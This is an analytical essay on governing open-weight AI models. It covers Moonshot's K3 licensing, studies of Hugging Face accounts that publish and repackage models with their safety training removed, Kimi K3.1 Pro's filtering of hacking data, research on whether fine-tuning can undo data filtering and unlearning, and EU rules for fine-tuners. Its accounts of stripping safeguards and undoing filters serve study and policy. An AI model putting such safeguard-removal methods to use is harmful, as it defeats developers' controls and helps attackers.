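With K3, Moonshot has moved from requiring credit to requiring payment, which it is better able to enforce. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, and analysts cited in Reuters' *China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026) expect few customers to run it themselves because of the computing costs. Most will use a host instead, and hosts are large, visible and afraid of lawsuits. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls the $20 million threshold "comically low", since almost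 every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

Reuters' sources said in August that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services. The talks were at an early stage, but some smaller platforms had already signed similar agreements. When the weights came out in July, Willison found seven providers offering K3, most of them charging the same price as Moonshot.

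Agreements like these could restore some of the control a developer normally gives up at release. Moonshot could require hosts to screen for misuse and end the contract of any host that refused. The unresolved points Reuters lists are commercial: how to split the revenue, who gets access to data, and how to audit the amount of text processed. But a developer watching for misuse would want much the same access and audits. Moonshot still writes separate terms for each generation, and its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists a new licence.

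The contracts also give others some control over the model. Interconnected warns that they expose K3 to a possible American ban, and the US Treasury Secretary has said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist. American officials accuse Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's model Fable and of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally. Moonshot denies the copying. If a blacklisting forced American hosts to end their agreements, a company such as Harvey might have to move its product to another base model within weeks. Anyone who already had the weights and enough computing power could keep running K3.

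## Copies without safety training and the few accounts that repackage them

Contracts give a developer some control over a company such as Harvey, but hardly any over an anonymous account that publishes a model without its safety training. Anyone with a model's weights can remove that training at low cost. Many people have done so and posted the altered models on Hugging Face, where researchers have counted them and studied who supplies them.

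Removing safety training usually works. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five ordinary ones. On average, the altered models complied at least partly with 80% of the requests, and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. Model size made no clear difference to compliance. The test did not measure whether the answers would have helped a criminal, and some requests were unsafe only by the standards of Chinese regulators, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence. Even so, safety training does little to stop anyone who is willing to download an altered model.

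### Producers and redistributors

*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), gives the most detailed account of the supply. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything published by 15 accounts known to be prolific. This yielded 17,727 candidate repositories. The company then sorted them with OpenAI's GPT-5, which classified about 30% as false hits.

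That left 12,360 repositories, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of these, 3,471 held models from which the uploader had removed the safety training, and 8,164 held compressed copies of such models. The rest held merged models and collections of training data.

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that publish originals, which it calls producers, and at least 1,011 redistributors. Only 24% of producers, or about 250 accounts, also redistribute.

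A keyword search can find only models whose uploaders advertise what they have removed. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, instead traced links between models, such as which descended from which and which were trained on harmful data. They identified more than 11,000 altered models by August 2025. Sokhansanj's keyword search a month later found 8,608. The gap suggests that keyword searches miss many altered models, although the two studies may have defined them differently, and the software that Lin and colleagues trained to spot them will have made some mistakes.

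The 10a Labs counts are approximate for other reasons too. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting against human judgement. The model counts leave out private repositories and every other host, including Alibaba's ModelScope. Because the researchers searched 15 big accounts more thoroughly than the rest, they may have slightly overstated the busiest producers' output.

### Why copies outlast the original

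A redistributor's compressed copy is a complete model in a separate account, so it runs without the original. If Hugging Face deletes the original, the copy stays up until somebody finds and reports it too. Other copies may be in other companies' registries or on the hard drives of people who downloaded them.

The 10a Labs data contain an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, but the copies are very unevenly spread. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine for each. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9. The average also doesn't show how many originals have no copies. And because the researchers counted repositories, a redistributor that publishes the same model in two formats counts twice, so the copies of a model may come from fewer accounts than the average suggests.

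10a Labs conclude that removing originals does not meaningfully reduce availability. That is very plausible, given how hosting works, but they did not track what happened to the copies of any deleted original. Their one example is weak. The second-largest redistributor and its 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. They write that these models persist downstream, but the 936 were themselves downstream copies, and nobody has counted how many of them exist elsewhere. Somebody probably kept most of the popular ones, though the obscure ones may be gone.

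### How concentrated the repackaging is

About 61% of producers published only one altered model, although 22 accounts made 31% of the originals. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three redistributors responsible for 52% of the copies.

The five largest redistributors make 36%, 11%, 4%, 3% and 2% of the copies. They contribute 0.130 + 0.012 + 0.002 + 0.001 + 0.0004, or about 0.14, to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of squared shares. The other thousand or so redistributors make 44% of the copies, but none makes more than 2%, so together they add less than 0.01. Repackaging is about as concentrated as if seven accounts each made an equal share of the copies.

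The largest account contributes almost nine-tenths of the 0.14 index. A host trying to reduce the number of altered copies on its site would therefore achieve more by dealing with this account than by pursuing hundreds of producers who each uploaded one model. Enforcement would then quickly get harder, because the index for the remaining copies would be about 0.05, equivalent to some 20 accounts of equal size.

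10a Labs describe redistribution as the narrowest point in the supply, but it might not stay narrow if accounts were closed. Compressing a model is largely automatic, and the originals are public, so another account could take over the work of one that closed. Prato's inspectors had this problem with sewing workshops, whose owners reopened under new names, and a Hugging Face account is much easier to replace than a workshop's sewing machines. Removing an account could eliminate at most its share of the copies, and the lasting effect would probably be smaller.

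Removing these accounts would also affect people who have nothing to do with altered models. The third-largest redistributor, a student developer, has converted more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 are in the 10a Labs count. The fourth-largest is a community of about 4,000 members that converts models for Apple computers. A host could instead delete only the altered copies, but it would then have to identify each one.

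Some of these accounts may not be independent. The student describes himself as part of the largest redistributor's team. If the two count as one, they have 40% of the copies, and the top five's contribution to the index rises to about 0.17.

### What people download

Sokhansanj's study counts downloads, which is a useful check because an account can publish thousands of copies that nobody wants. The study covers language models on Hugging Face up to 9 September 2025.

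| | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 8,608 | 12,360 |
| Accounts | 1,303 | At least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, with some overlap |
| How they sorted the search results | Fixed rules applied to model descriptions | GPT-5 |
| What they used to measure concentration | Downloads | Number of compressed copies |
| Share of the top five accounts | 60.6% | 56% |

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads, with no figure for about a tenth of the repositories. The top 20 accounts had 85.8% of them. (The abstract credits over 60% of downloads to the top 5% of accounts, and 10a Labs repeat the percentage. But 5% of 1,303 is 65 accounts, which can't have a smaller share than the top 20. The body of the paper makes clear that it means five accounts.)

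The total is small for the Hub. One ordinary mid-sized model from Alibaba had 38.4 million downloads at the time, nearly as many as all the altered models together. Sokhansanj's search terms also included "roleplay", so the results will include some models that people trained for storytelling without meaning to remove safeguards.

The same account leads in both studies, with 18.5% of Sokhansanj's repositories and 36% of the copies that 10a Labs counted. Most of that difference comes from what each figure leaves out. The account has about 24% of all 12,360 repositories in the later study.

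The two studies disagree more seriously about whether compressed copies matter. 10a Labs argue that redistribution is what makes altered models usable. Sokhansanj found that compressed versions made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, and concluded that people mostly prefer full-size versions of fairly small models.

The 10.1% figure for compressed models' share of downloads is almost certainly too low. The leading account, which 10a Labs class as a redistributor, had 21.5% of all downloads by itself. Sokhansanj identified compressed models by their labels and treated unlabelled models as full-size, which probably misclassified many compressed copies. The true share could still be well below half.

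As further evidence for their view, 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub, the main site for sharing computer code, that use, recommend or default to an altered model. The number of new programs grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This growth began months before production of altered models rose sharply in November 2025, so a larger supply of models did not start it.

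The programs tend to use models that are easy to obtain. About 43% mention one registry of ready-to-run models, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. A single family of altered models, which the registry offers by default, is behind 30% of the programs. This suggests that a few easily available models matter more than the thousands of others. The timing is weaker evidence, because programs that use ordinary models were presumably multiplying too, and 10a Labs did not compare the two groups.

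### The two tiers and Prato's division of labour

The split between producers and redistributors looks a little like the one between Prato's weavers and dyers. Each group does one stage of the work, and most accounts keep to their own. Redistributors also respond to orders of a sort, since the largest takes requests from the public on a page with about 3,000 discussions.

But a Prato weaver needed the dyer, because dyeing took equipment and skill that the weaver lacked. An account that removes a model's safety training can usually also compress the modified model, and about 250 accounts do both. Dividing the work between accounts saves effort, but the work could go on without it.

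Producers and redistributors also don't need to deal with each other, because redistributors take what producers have made public. 10a Labs saw no explicit coordination between the two groups, but it could see only public records, so some people may have private arrangements.

One company does behave rather like an *impannatore*. It sells access to AI models, and it commissioned a specialist producer to make one that would hardly ever refuse a request, which it then offered to its own customers. Volunteers then did ordinary copying, publishing 73 repackaged versions of the commissioned model.

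Skill is also becoming less important. Producers published about 89 originals a month until late 2025, when new software largely automated the work. Afterwards they published about 338 a month. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Newcomers to this trade need very little of the kind of knowledge that Piore and Sabel's districts depended on, which took years to acquire.

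Nothing in either study suggests that the accounts restrain one another. They compete partly on removing safeguards, which a community worried about harm would want to limit. The company that commissioned its own model advertises that the model refuses only 2.2% of requests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an uploader claiming a refusal rate of 7.5% for harmful requests, and others who openly market their models for cyberattacks. In Prato, agreements on wages and subcontracting rates blocked the easiest way for a firm to undercut its neighbours. Here, no agreement discourages an account from attracting users by removing more of a model's safeguards than its competitors do.

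This evidence suggests that safety training fails mainly because of copying. One producer altered models from 72 base families in 79 days. That account and the largest redistributor could probably supply most of what people want on their own, including versions of new base models as they come out. The hundreds of other accounts make the supply harder to shut down, because any of them could step in. These accounts can all do much the same thing, whereas a district depends on members who do different things.

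### What harm has anyone shown?

The best evidence of harm would be a crime that someone committed with an altered model and could not have committed with an ordinary one. The published evidence includes no such case, partly because people run these models on their own machines, where nobody else can see what they ask.

10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 programs, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The category covers programs for hacking, fraud and malware but also, much more loosely, any program whose content specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. Only 266 of the 1,643 were cybersecurity tools or malware generators, so even if all of those were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 were something else. GPT-5 or a similar automated system again assigned the label without human checks, and it describes a program's apparent purpose, not how anyone used it. Most of the programs have few followers.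 Together, all 1,643 had about 11,600 stars on GitHub, an average of seven each.

Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from 2026, mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Someone on a cybercrime forum who wanted help with scam calls got advice on removing a model's safeguards. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, worries most that the enthusiasm of some altered models may encourage a person who has nobody else to talk to. These anecdotes make misuse credible, and Lin and colleagues cite earlier research on criminals who ran malicious services on altered models. None of this evidence shows how often misuse happens or how much difference the alterations made.

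The most serious recent warning came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which reported on 24 November 2026 that cyberattacks using AI had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It linked the rise to attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorised access to models through the developers' own services, so some of the attackers were not using open weights.

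The NCSC did not say whether the open models were altered, and they may not have needed to be. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that the safeguards on older open models are easy to overcome, and that an attacker whose request is refused can start a new session and try again. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports his remarks and one of CrowdStrike's cases, an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker gave the AI only rudimentary instructions, and it found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. If unaltered models will do this with a little persistence, altered copies save attackers some trouble but may not add many attacks.

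It is also unclear how much of the rise is additional crime. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, though they worked faster and more cheaply. Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of weaknesses AI was uncovering, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both statements could be true if some attackers had switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

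The danger could grow as open models improve. Stokel-Walker describes tests by Anthropic in September 2026 in which a recent open-weight model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the same model complied with every harmful request once its safeguards were gone. An altered copy of such a model is more useful to a criminal than any copy available when Sokhansanj's study ended.

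Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, makes the best case for worrying about the copies in particular. Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from offering the result to everyone. If so, the redistributors mostly help curious, lazy or unskilled people, who are individually less dangerous than a professional gang but far more numerous.

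### Legitimate uses

Many people want altered models for lawful reasons. A security researcher may need one to analyse malicious code when an ordinary model refuses. Hunter says police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack, and others use them for adult fiction or because they are tired of refusals to harmless questions. 10a Labs classed 75% of the programs it found as ambiguous. Across the whole collection, the largest groups were general chatbots (37%), cybersecurity tools (16%) and document-processing tools (16%).

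There is also a political argument for removing refusals. The developer of one popular removal program told NPR that a very small set of companies now decides what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power for good. The first claim is hard to dismiss when a model's developer must satisfy Chinese censors, since removing the model's refusals may let people discuss Tibet as well as explosives. The second is weaker, because a model that will explain how to attack a hospital gives some power to attackers as well as to ordinary people.

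Police forces and established security firms could probably get by with vetted access to less restricted models, like the access Z.AI gave its security partners before releasing GLM-5.3. Novelists and independent researchers would find it harder to get. Sokhansanj suggests giving people models whose values they can adjust, so that someone who objects to a few needless refusals does not have to choose a model with almost no safeguards. This would do nothing about people who want help with a crime, but it might leave the redistributors with fewer ordinary customers.

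## Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing dangerous knowledge before release

Removing a model's refusals exposes only what the model has already learned, so a developer can protect against this by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. This is the strongest control a developer has over open weights, because whatever the model never learned is missing from every copy, no matter who repackages it. Moonshot AI tried a version of this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It launched the model on 23 October 2026 and released the weights on 4 November.

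### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's launch post on its Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as the earlier K3 with much more post-training, the work that follows a model's main training run. This included reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields. As Moonshot AI increased this training, the model also became better at exploiting software flaws. The company traced this to security material in the general data for an intermediate training stage and to security tasks among the reinforcement-learning problems. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

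The company then compared the result with a build that had kept the security data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code it should not run. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other models.

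| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security data left in | 90.5% |

Removing the dangerous knowledge prevented about a sixth of the model's improvement over K3, a difference an attacker would hardly notice. The unfiltered build scored 57 points higher than K3, and the released model kept 48 of those points. This loss doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

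The 81% figure is hard to interpret outside this test. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the American and British AI safety institutes tested K3 in July on 41 tasks from a different benchmark, and it never ran code of its own. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, so Moonshot's test is probably easier, perhaps because of the hint. Moonshot's test also starts from known flaws. A high score is weak evidence that a model can discover new ones or carry out the rest of an attack, such as moving through a company's network unnoticed.

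The comparison also covers only the model as Moonshot trained it. For an open-weight model, what it can do after others train it further matters more. Nobody appears to have published a test between 4 November and early December of whether further training restores the knowledge Moonshot removed.

### Why filtering should outlast refusals

Safety training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Models acquire most of that knowledge in the main training run, and Casper and colleagues point out that it is hard to remove afterwards. Fine-tuning away the refusals is therefore enough to make the knowledge available again.

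Developers have also tried "unlearning", which is further training meant to erase a subject, but it has mostly had the same weakness. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning can consistently undo existing unlearning methods within several hundred steps, each a small update to the weights.

Whoever undoes a filter must supply the missing knowledge and understand the subject well enough to tell whether the model has learned it correctly. That is harder than getting a model to stop refusing.

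### How well filtered models held up

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they filtered out biology that is related to bioweapons but fairly harmless in itself. They checked every document against a list of keywords. The strictest filter dropped any document with two or more of the listed terms, about 8% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier (a model that sorts text) to recheck some of those documents. Screening took less than 1% of the computing that went into training.

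Measuring whether the filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge was hard because the standard test is multiple-choice with four options, and always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

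The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models' scores were still low after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. That was more than ten times the retraining that the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles wore away one of those safeguards but did not affect the filtered models. This matters because ordinary customisers often weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to.

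Filtering did not stop models from answering well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. Adding circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably add that a person who can find such a passage could also read it without a model.

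Filtering training data also seems to work badly against tendencies such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. Other teams that filtered out toxic text sometimes ended up with models that were easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise facts that appear in few documents, while a general tendency can arise from almost anything. Their attempt to go further by training models on false biology also failed, because it often raised the models' scores.

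The researchers describe 300 million tokens as a small amount in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can usually run thousands more. They expect the data to be the main obstacle. The harmless stand-in data and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset would need rarer expertise.

### Later experiments

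A filter that works on whole documents can miss short passages. OpenAI tried to train GPT-2 on English alone, but the model picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use this example to argue for removing individual tokens. Their models, of up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too weak to show any dangerous ability, so they tried removing medical knowledge instead.

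The largest token-filtered model did as poorly on medical text as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents instead was much less effective, equivalent to training with 1/30 of the compute. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Filtering did little harm to other subjects, apart from a slight loss in biology.

The results for tampering were less impressive. To restore the largest model to the level of an unfiltered one, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as much medical text after token filtering as after a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. Larger models also needed less retraining relative to their original training. This trend was measured only in small models, and K3 has more than 1,500 times as many parameters as the largest of them, but it suggests that filtering becomes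 relatively easier to undo as models grow.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering by suppressing the filtered subject, again medicine, during training. They trained mostly on filtered data, but every 50 steps they added one that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the medical documents they had removed. Undoing the filter then took 20 times as much retraining as with filtering alone in their largest model, which had about a billion parameters, but only three times as much in their smallest.

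Even so, every method they tested failed within their budget. The filter alone lasted for about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, and adding suppression raised that to 2.1 million. O'Brien and colleagues' filter had lasted about 3,000 times as long as the filter alone did here.

Most of that gap probably comes from what each team measured. Glarou and Jaggi measured how long a filtered model took to predict the wording of medical papers as well as an unfiltered model could. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions. A model can presumably learn a field's vocabulary and style long before it learns the facts. The studies also covered different subjects and used models of different sizes, so there is no single figure for how long the effect of filtering lasts.

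A developer cannot work out the figure from the filter either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that even a perfect filter does not determine how quickly later training can teach a model the missing subject.

Makers of biological models, which work with genes and proteins instead of text, already rely on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, and that the open version of ESM3 was trained without many viral proteins. Other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities by training it further on viral genomes. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they could not tell how much of the filter's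 effect they had undone.

### How far this applies to K3.1 Pro

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data from the start of training, whereas Moonshot left security material out only after K3's main training was complete. K3.1 Pro presumably still has whatever K3 had learned about hacking. It was worth not adding to that knowledge, but experiments on models that were never trained on a subject are poor evidence for how long the effect of Moonshot's removal will last.

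Hacking is also a difficult subject to filter. Breaking into a program takes a few facts about its flaw and a great deal of general skill at reading code, using tools and sticking with a long task. Moonshot was trying to improve those skills because its customers want them for ordinary programming, which probably explains why the exploit score rose by 48 points even without the security data. An attacker can also normally give the model the program itself, and sometimes its source code. Filtering failed for O'Brien and colleagues when the model could work from supplied material in this way.

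Few people would bother to undo the removal, since the model would then solve at most a few more tasks. Filtering out dangerous biology from the start of training would give them more reason to try, but would also make it much harder to succeed.

Restoring a subject that has been thoroughly filtered out of a model is also the kind of tampering most likely to need a division of labour. A group restoring dangerous biology would need much the same range of skills as Harvey and its suppliers brought to K3, and would have to find people willing to help. There appears to be no published case of this with an open model. However, one well-funded team could do it alone, and others could then simply copy the resulting model.

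### Rival suppliers

According to Moonshot's own figures, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, was better than K3.1 Pro at exploiting software flaws. One developer's filter protects people only if attackers have no reason to use another developer's model instead.

Z.AI had taken nearly the opposite approach. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the company deliberately added training data and tasks that rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws. This helps defenders, who need to find flaws before attackers do, but the model also became much better at building working exploits. Z.AI delayed releasing the weights because of that risk, which gave its security partners a head start. In Anthropic's September tests, GLM-5.3 wrote some working browser attacks and refused nothing once its safeguards were gone. Changes Moonshot makes to its own training data can't affect what GLM-5.3 is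 able to do.

The difficulty grows with the number of capable developers. Suppose five companies can each train a model good enough to matter, and each has an 80% chance of filtering it properly. If they decide independently, the chance that all five filter properly is 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's rule for deciding how much to remove, which is that its open models should not be better at hacking than the best existing model of any kind. The company says K3.1 Pro still trails closed models that have been publicly available for at least three months. It also says open weights help organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody else examines.

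The rule makes sense for a single company, since a release adds less danger if attackers can already rent a better model. But rented models come with safeguards, and their owners can close attackers' accounts. It would be fairer to compare an open model without its refusals to a closed model as the public can use it. By that standard, an open model could let attackers do more even if it scores lower on a benchmark. The limit also rises whenever a closed developer releases a stronger model.

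Moonshot may lose customers by filtering more thoroughly than DeepSeek, because a security firm choosing an open model has a reason to prefer DeepSeek's. Small employers in the Italian districts had a similar problem with wages, and accepted a minimum only when a union could enforce it across the whole trade. Here, though, the competitors are a handful of large developers. The thousands of people who adapt their models have almost no part in this competition, and the pressure to filter less would remain even if they all stopped.

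A government could impose such a floor on the developers in its own country. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba are all Chinese, and in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. AsiaOne reports that the rules were still a draft, open for public comment. It is unclear whether publishing the weights of a general-purpose model would count as exporting such a tool.

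### What a head start is worth

Open models trail the best closed ones, so controls at closed developers can still delay unsupervised public access to a given capability. The research group Epoch AI put the delay for hacking skills at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who writes about language models, found a shorter delay for general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale, and that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

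The two estimates are compatible, because a model can be closer to the leaders in general than in hacking. Epoch AI also published its figure a week before K3.1 Pro came out, so the gap in hacking may have narrowed since.

During those months a closed developer keeps its power to screen, ban and withdraw, and it can give trusted customers more than it gives the public. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a closed model without the risky knowledge and letting it look that knowledge up only for approved users. The delay only postpones the damage unless defenders use it to find and repair flaws with the stronger closed models before attackers have an open model of similar ability.

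The controls may also lengthen the delay. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a rival that trained on Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. This could explain why K3 did well on standard benchmarks but very badly in the institutes' exploit test. Moonshot denies such copying, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Whatever the cause, Moonshot's own exploit score then more than doubled in about three months.

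If exploit scores had risen steadily from K3 to the unfiltered build, the 9.5 points removed by Moonshot's filter would represent a little over two weeks of progress. They may represent more, because points near the top of a test are usually harder to gain. But DeepSeek's open model was already ahead of the filtered model on the day Moonshot announced it.

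## Who answers for a fine-tuned model: European and Californian law

Governments can also place duties on people who modify a model. The European Union's AI Act does so in principle, but the European Commission has set the threshold so high that ordinary fine-tuning falls far below it. California nearly made original developers responsible for many of the models that others build from theirs, but settled for duties on the developers of the largest models.

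### The one-third rule

The AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the provider, meaning whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. A provider must document the model for regulators, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

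The Act's preamble recognises that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't specify how much change that takes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indication of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

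A company that cannot find out or estimate the original compute uses a fallback threshold. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, because 10^23 is the Commission's rough minimum for a general-purpose model.

The rule applies only to those other than the original provider. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that further training by the original provider never creates a new model. If Alibaba doubled the training of a Qwen model, it would remain responsible for it.

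For many language models, the Commission accepts 6 × parameters × training tokens as an estimate of training compute. (Each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model processes text, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust that parameter.) Suppose a developer trains a model with 32 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, and another company fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens of its own.

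- The original training took 6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion, or about 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP.
- A third of that is 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- The fine-tuning takes 6 × 32 billion × 50 million, or about 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

The threshold is 240,000 times the compute the company used. The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes from the amount of text. The company trained on roughly 500 novels' worth of text and would have needed about 120 million novels' worth to become a provider.

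Under the fallback, the company's threshold would be about 70 times lower if it could not estimate the original compute, so, oddly, a company that knows less about its base model faces a stricter limit. Even then, the company's fine-tuning would use only about 1/3,500 of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

### Which specialists would qualify

Even Harvey's legal model Tenet probably falls short of the threshold. The European Commission also allows an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. Assuming a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and 50% use, Tenet's two months of training on about 150 chips took about 10^24 FLOP. If its base model, Kimi K3, took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold is more than three times what Tenet used. If Tenet had crossed it, Harvey would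 have been the provider, not Fireworks, because the Commission holds responsible whoever has a model made and puts it on the market.

Cursor's Composer 2 is the clearest exception among the models in the earlier cases. One of Cursor's executives estimated that the company's own training took three times as much compute as the base model. If so, it exceeded the threshold ninefold, and Cursor would be a provider in its own right wherever it offers the model in the EU. The finished model might also count as having systemic risk, since the total would pass 10^25 FLOP if the base model took more than 2.5 × 10^24.

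A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only the change, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and carry out the full set of risk duties.

Providers of open-source models without systemic risk do not have to write documentation for regulators and other companies, or appoint an EU representative if they are based outside the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. To qualify for these exemptions, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and basic information about its design and use.

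A developer does not qualify for the exemption just by calling its model open. A licence that imposes extra conditions on companies above a certain number of users does not qualify, which would rule out Meta's licence for recent Llama models. A licence that requires payment above a certain scale, as Moonshot's does for hosts of Kimi K3, does not qualify either. The Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, so a developer can ban some dangerous uses without losing the exemption.

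### Do small changes add up?

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) says the guidelines leave open whether even one company's successive changes count together, and advises companies to keep a running total. The guidelines are no clearer about successive changes by different companies. Suppose four firms in turn each add training worth 10% of the original compute. The final model has had 40% more training than the original, but no firm has used more than a third of the original compute, so read literally, the guidelines make none of them a provider.

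When deciding whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, the European Commission does include the compute behind any weights that the developer reused or merged. Its draft guidelines of April 2025 also applied this to modifiers, so anyone whose changes took a smaller model's total above 10^25 would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). A firm that added 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 would have qualified. Under the final guidelines it is not a provider, because it used less than a third of the original compute.

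Adding everyone's changes together would make little difference to whether the rule covers ordinary fine-tuning. Even if the roughly 150,000 Qwen derivatives on the Hub were all fine-tunes on 50 million tokens each, applied in succession to the 32-billion-parameter model in the example, their total compute would still be less than two-thirds of the threshold. The rule misses these changes because they use so little compute, and it would miss them even if one person made them all.

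### The Commission's reasons and the case against them

The Commission chose a test based on compute because many different companies can estimate compute fairly easily. It expects heavy retraining to change a model noticeably and to use enough new data to raise copyright questions. It also argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect systemic risk. The threshold is a fraction of the original compute because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed figure would have been stricter on people who modify large models.

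The rest of the case is about burden. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most developers should be able to build on existing models without excessive regulation. This is a good reason not to demand a copyright policy from every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model to produce an illustration style. The guidelines say that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, and describe it as mainly forward-looking.

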